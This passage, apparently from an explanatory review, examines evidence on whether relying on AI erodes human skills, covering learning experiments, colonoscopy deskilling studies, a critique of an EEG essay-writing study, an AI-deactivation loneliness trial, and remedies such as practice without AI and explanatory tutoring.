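| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% |
| *No AI available* | – | 77% |

These results don't show that asking for hints protects people, because participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who ignored it did better than those who never had it, although neither group got any help from it. The people who ignored it were probably already better at fractions or more motivated, and the same may be true of those who asked for hints. The groups did about equally well on the test beforehand, but it had only three easy questions, so it may have missed differences between them. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the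 same limitation, because its participants also chose whether to ask for AI help. Those who had asked for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't.

Fifteen minutes is too short to forget fractions, so the people who had used AI probably missed some useful practice or tried less hard once they no longer had the AI. They had little reason to persist because their pay didn't depend on their answers.

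Longer experiments have had conflicting results. Fan reports that in one with 120 people, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. In another, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained after a week. The people who gained most had used the assistant to explain concepts. Outside the laboratory, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) linked signs of AI reliance to slower improvement in some competitive programmers but not in others.

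Fan argues that the result depends on how much of the thinking people still do. This fits most of the findings, but experimenters have controlled only which tools people use, not how much thinking they do with them.

### Doctors after three months with AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where the AI was switched on for some examinations and off for others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

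In the three months before they started using AI, the clinicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations done without AI. The drop was 6 percentage points, but the plausible range is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

Examinations weren't randomly assigned to take place before or after the AI was introduced, so something else may have changed between the two periods. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. It would also be surprising if doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience lost much skill in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for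 the AI to point things out, a habit that might disappear more quickly than a lost skill would return.

A Norwegian trial fits that explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least five millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found them in 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards, but the rise from the first period to the last almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

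Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients. The Norwegian trial could have missed a small lasting loss, but its results for experienced doctors make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely, as far as polyp counts and adenoma counts can be compared.

### Essays and brain recordings

The most famous study in this area is also among the weakest. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), who included Pattie Maes, recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays with an AI model, with a search engine or with neither. After three sessions, 18 of them returned for a fourth, in which the AI users and the unaided writers swapped conditions. The researchers reported that AI users had the weakest connections between brain regions, remembered least of what they had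 written, and didn't fully recover when they wrote without AI. They called the cumulative effect "cognitive debt".

In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the study needed about 159 people, though they set a strict standard. They add that the researchers may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings, and that it isn't clear how they corrected for this. They also argue that weaker connections needn't mean less thought, because they could also reflect a different strategy or lower motivation.

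The memory result is less alarming than it sounds because the test was whether people could quote from their essays, and sentences written by an AI are unsurprisingly hard to quote. People who used a search engine quoted as well as those with no tool, which counts against the idea that any help from a tool does cumulative harm. The fourth session comes closest to testing whether people had lost a skill, but it had very few participants, used familiar essay topics, and lacked a comparison group that kept the same tool. The study therefore adds little to the evidence that AI makes people worse at writing.

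### Two weeks without AI

People who rely on an assistant may also turn to other people less. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for a randomly assigned period of either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks.

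Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. That is a small effect, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the break, the difference was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. People in the 14-day group also reported seeing more people in person, by 0.18 standard deviations. Their mood, general well-being and working hours didn't change detectably.

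One explanation is that people who can't ask an AI ask other people instead. In the 14-day group, 7.7% of answers about changes in social life mentioned turning to people for things they would otherwise have got from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes, but 42% reported little or no change. Zhao and colleagues analysed these answers only for the 14-day group, so the answers can't show how much more help people sought because of the break.

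Random assignment makes this better evidence than a survey, but participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. Someone who has agreed to give up AI for two weeks may make a point of seeing friends. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, though adjusting for this gave similar results. Of the 14-day group members who finished, 19% broke the rules. The study also included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out the most dependent users.

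Two weeks after the break, the 14-day group in Zhao and colleagues' study felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Neither difference had been significant at the end of the break. The study didn't test anyone's skills, so it doesn't show whether participants became more competent.

### When is it safe to lose a skill?

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it. Sailors once worked out their position from the sun and stars. GPS is quicker and more accurate, so most people at sea lose little by never learning the old method.

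This reply is convincing when the tool seldom fails and people can cope when it does. Bainbridge makes a similar point about industrial plants. If stopping a process is simple and cheap, the plant can shut down automatically and nobody has to take over, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-flight.

Whether practice is worthwhile depends on how often the tool fails and how much worse an unpractised person would handle the failure. Suppose Ana would need 12 hours a year to keep up her bookkeeping, and her agent fails once every two years. If being out of practice adds ten hours to the repair, she loses an average of five hours a year, which is less than the practice would take. If it adds 100 hours because she has to redo the accounts, she loses an average of 50 hours a year, so practice is well worth the time. A more dependable agent fails less often, but each failure may do more damage because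 she is less prepared for it.

The calculation assumes that Ana notices the failure. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* could have avoided running aground without steering by the stars, but they had to realise that the automated navigation was wrong. A sailor can check GPS against a chart and the coastline without knowing astronomy, whereas Ana has to understand accounts to check them. The comparison with GPS therefore fails when people need the lost skill to tell whether the tool is working.

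It also fails if the skill helps people decide what they want. A sailor using GPS still chooses the destination, but someone who has an assistant write every difficult letter may skip the thinking that would have shown them what they wanted to say.

### Practice, rotation and help that explains

Regular practice without AI is the most direct remedy for a fading skill. Bainbridge suggested letting plant operators take manual control for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach the basics, but training fast reactions takes a realistic one, and no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen. She therefore recommended teaching operators general strategies for such faults rather than specific responses. Mitchell and colleagues also want people who supervise AI agents to sometimes do the agents' work themselves, without AI.

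When doctors practise on real cases without AI, their patients may be worse off. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. It can also be hard to get people to practise without AI. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating supervisors between tasks, or between versions of the same task with and without AI. Moving between tasks should help with fatigue, but it won't preserve a skill unless people also do the work themselves. In the Polish study, doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and detection fell in those examinations. If AI caused the drop, alternating wasn't enough to prevent it.

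Help that explains has the best experimental support, at least for people who are still learning. In the trial by Bastani and colleagues, students who used the hint-giving tutor showed no detectable loss of skill, though they didn't become better at mathematics than students without AI. In another trial that Fan describes, 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI gave them feedback, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation. But learners can get too little help. In a trial with 329 students, those who received only questions to reflect on revised their work less often than those who also received direct suggestions.

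ChatGPT and Claude Code already have modes designed for learning. They suit Ana's trainee better than Ana, who uses an agent to save time and already knows how to do the work. They also depend on the trainee not asking for the answer in another window.

Ana could practise on closed cases instead. Once a month, she could decide a few old refund requests herself before looking at what the agent did. Her mistakes wouldn't cost any customer money, and each disagreement would give her a reason to check whether she or the agent was wrong.
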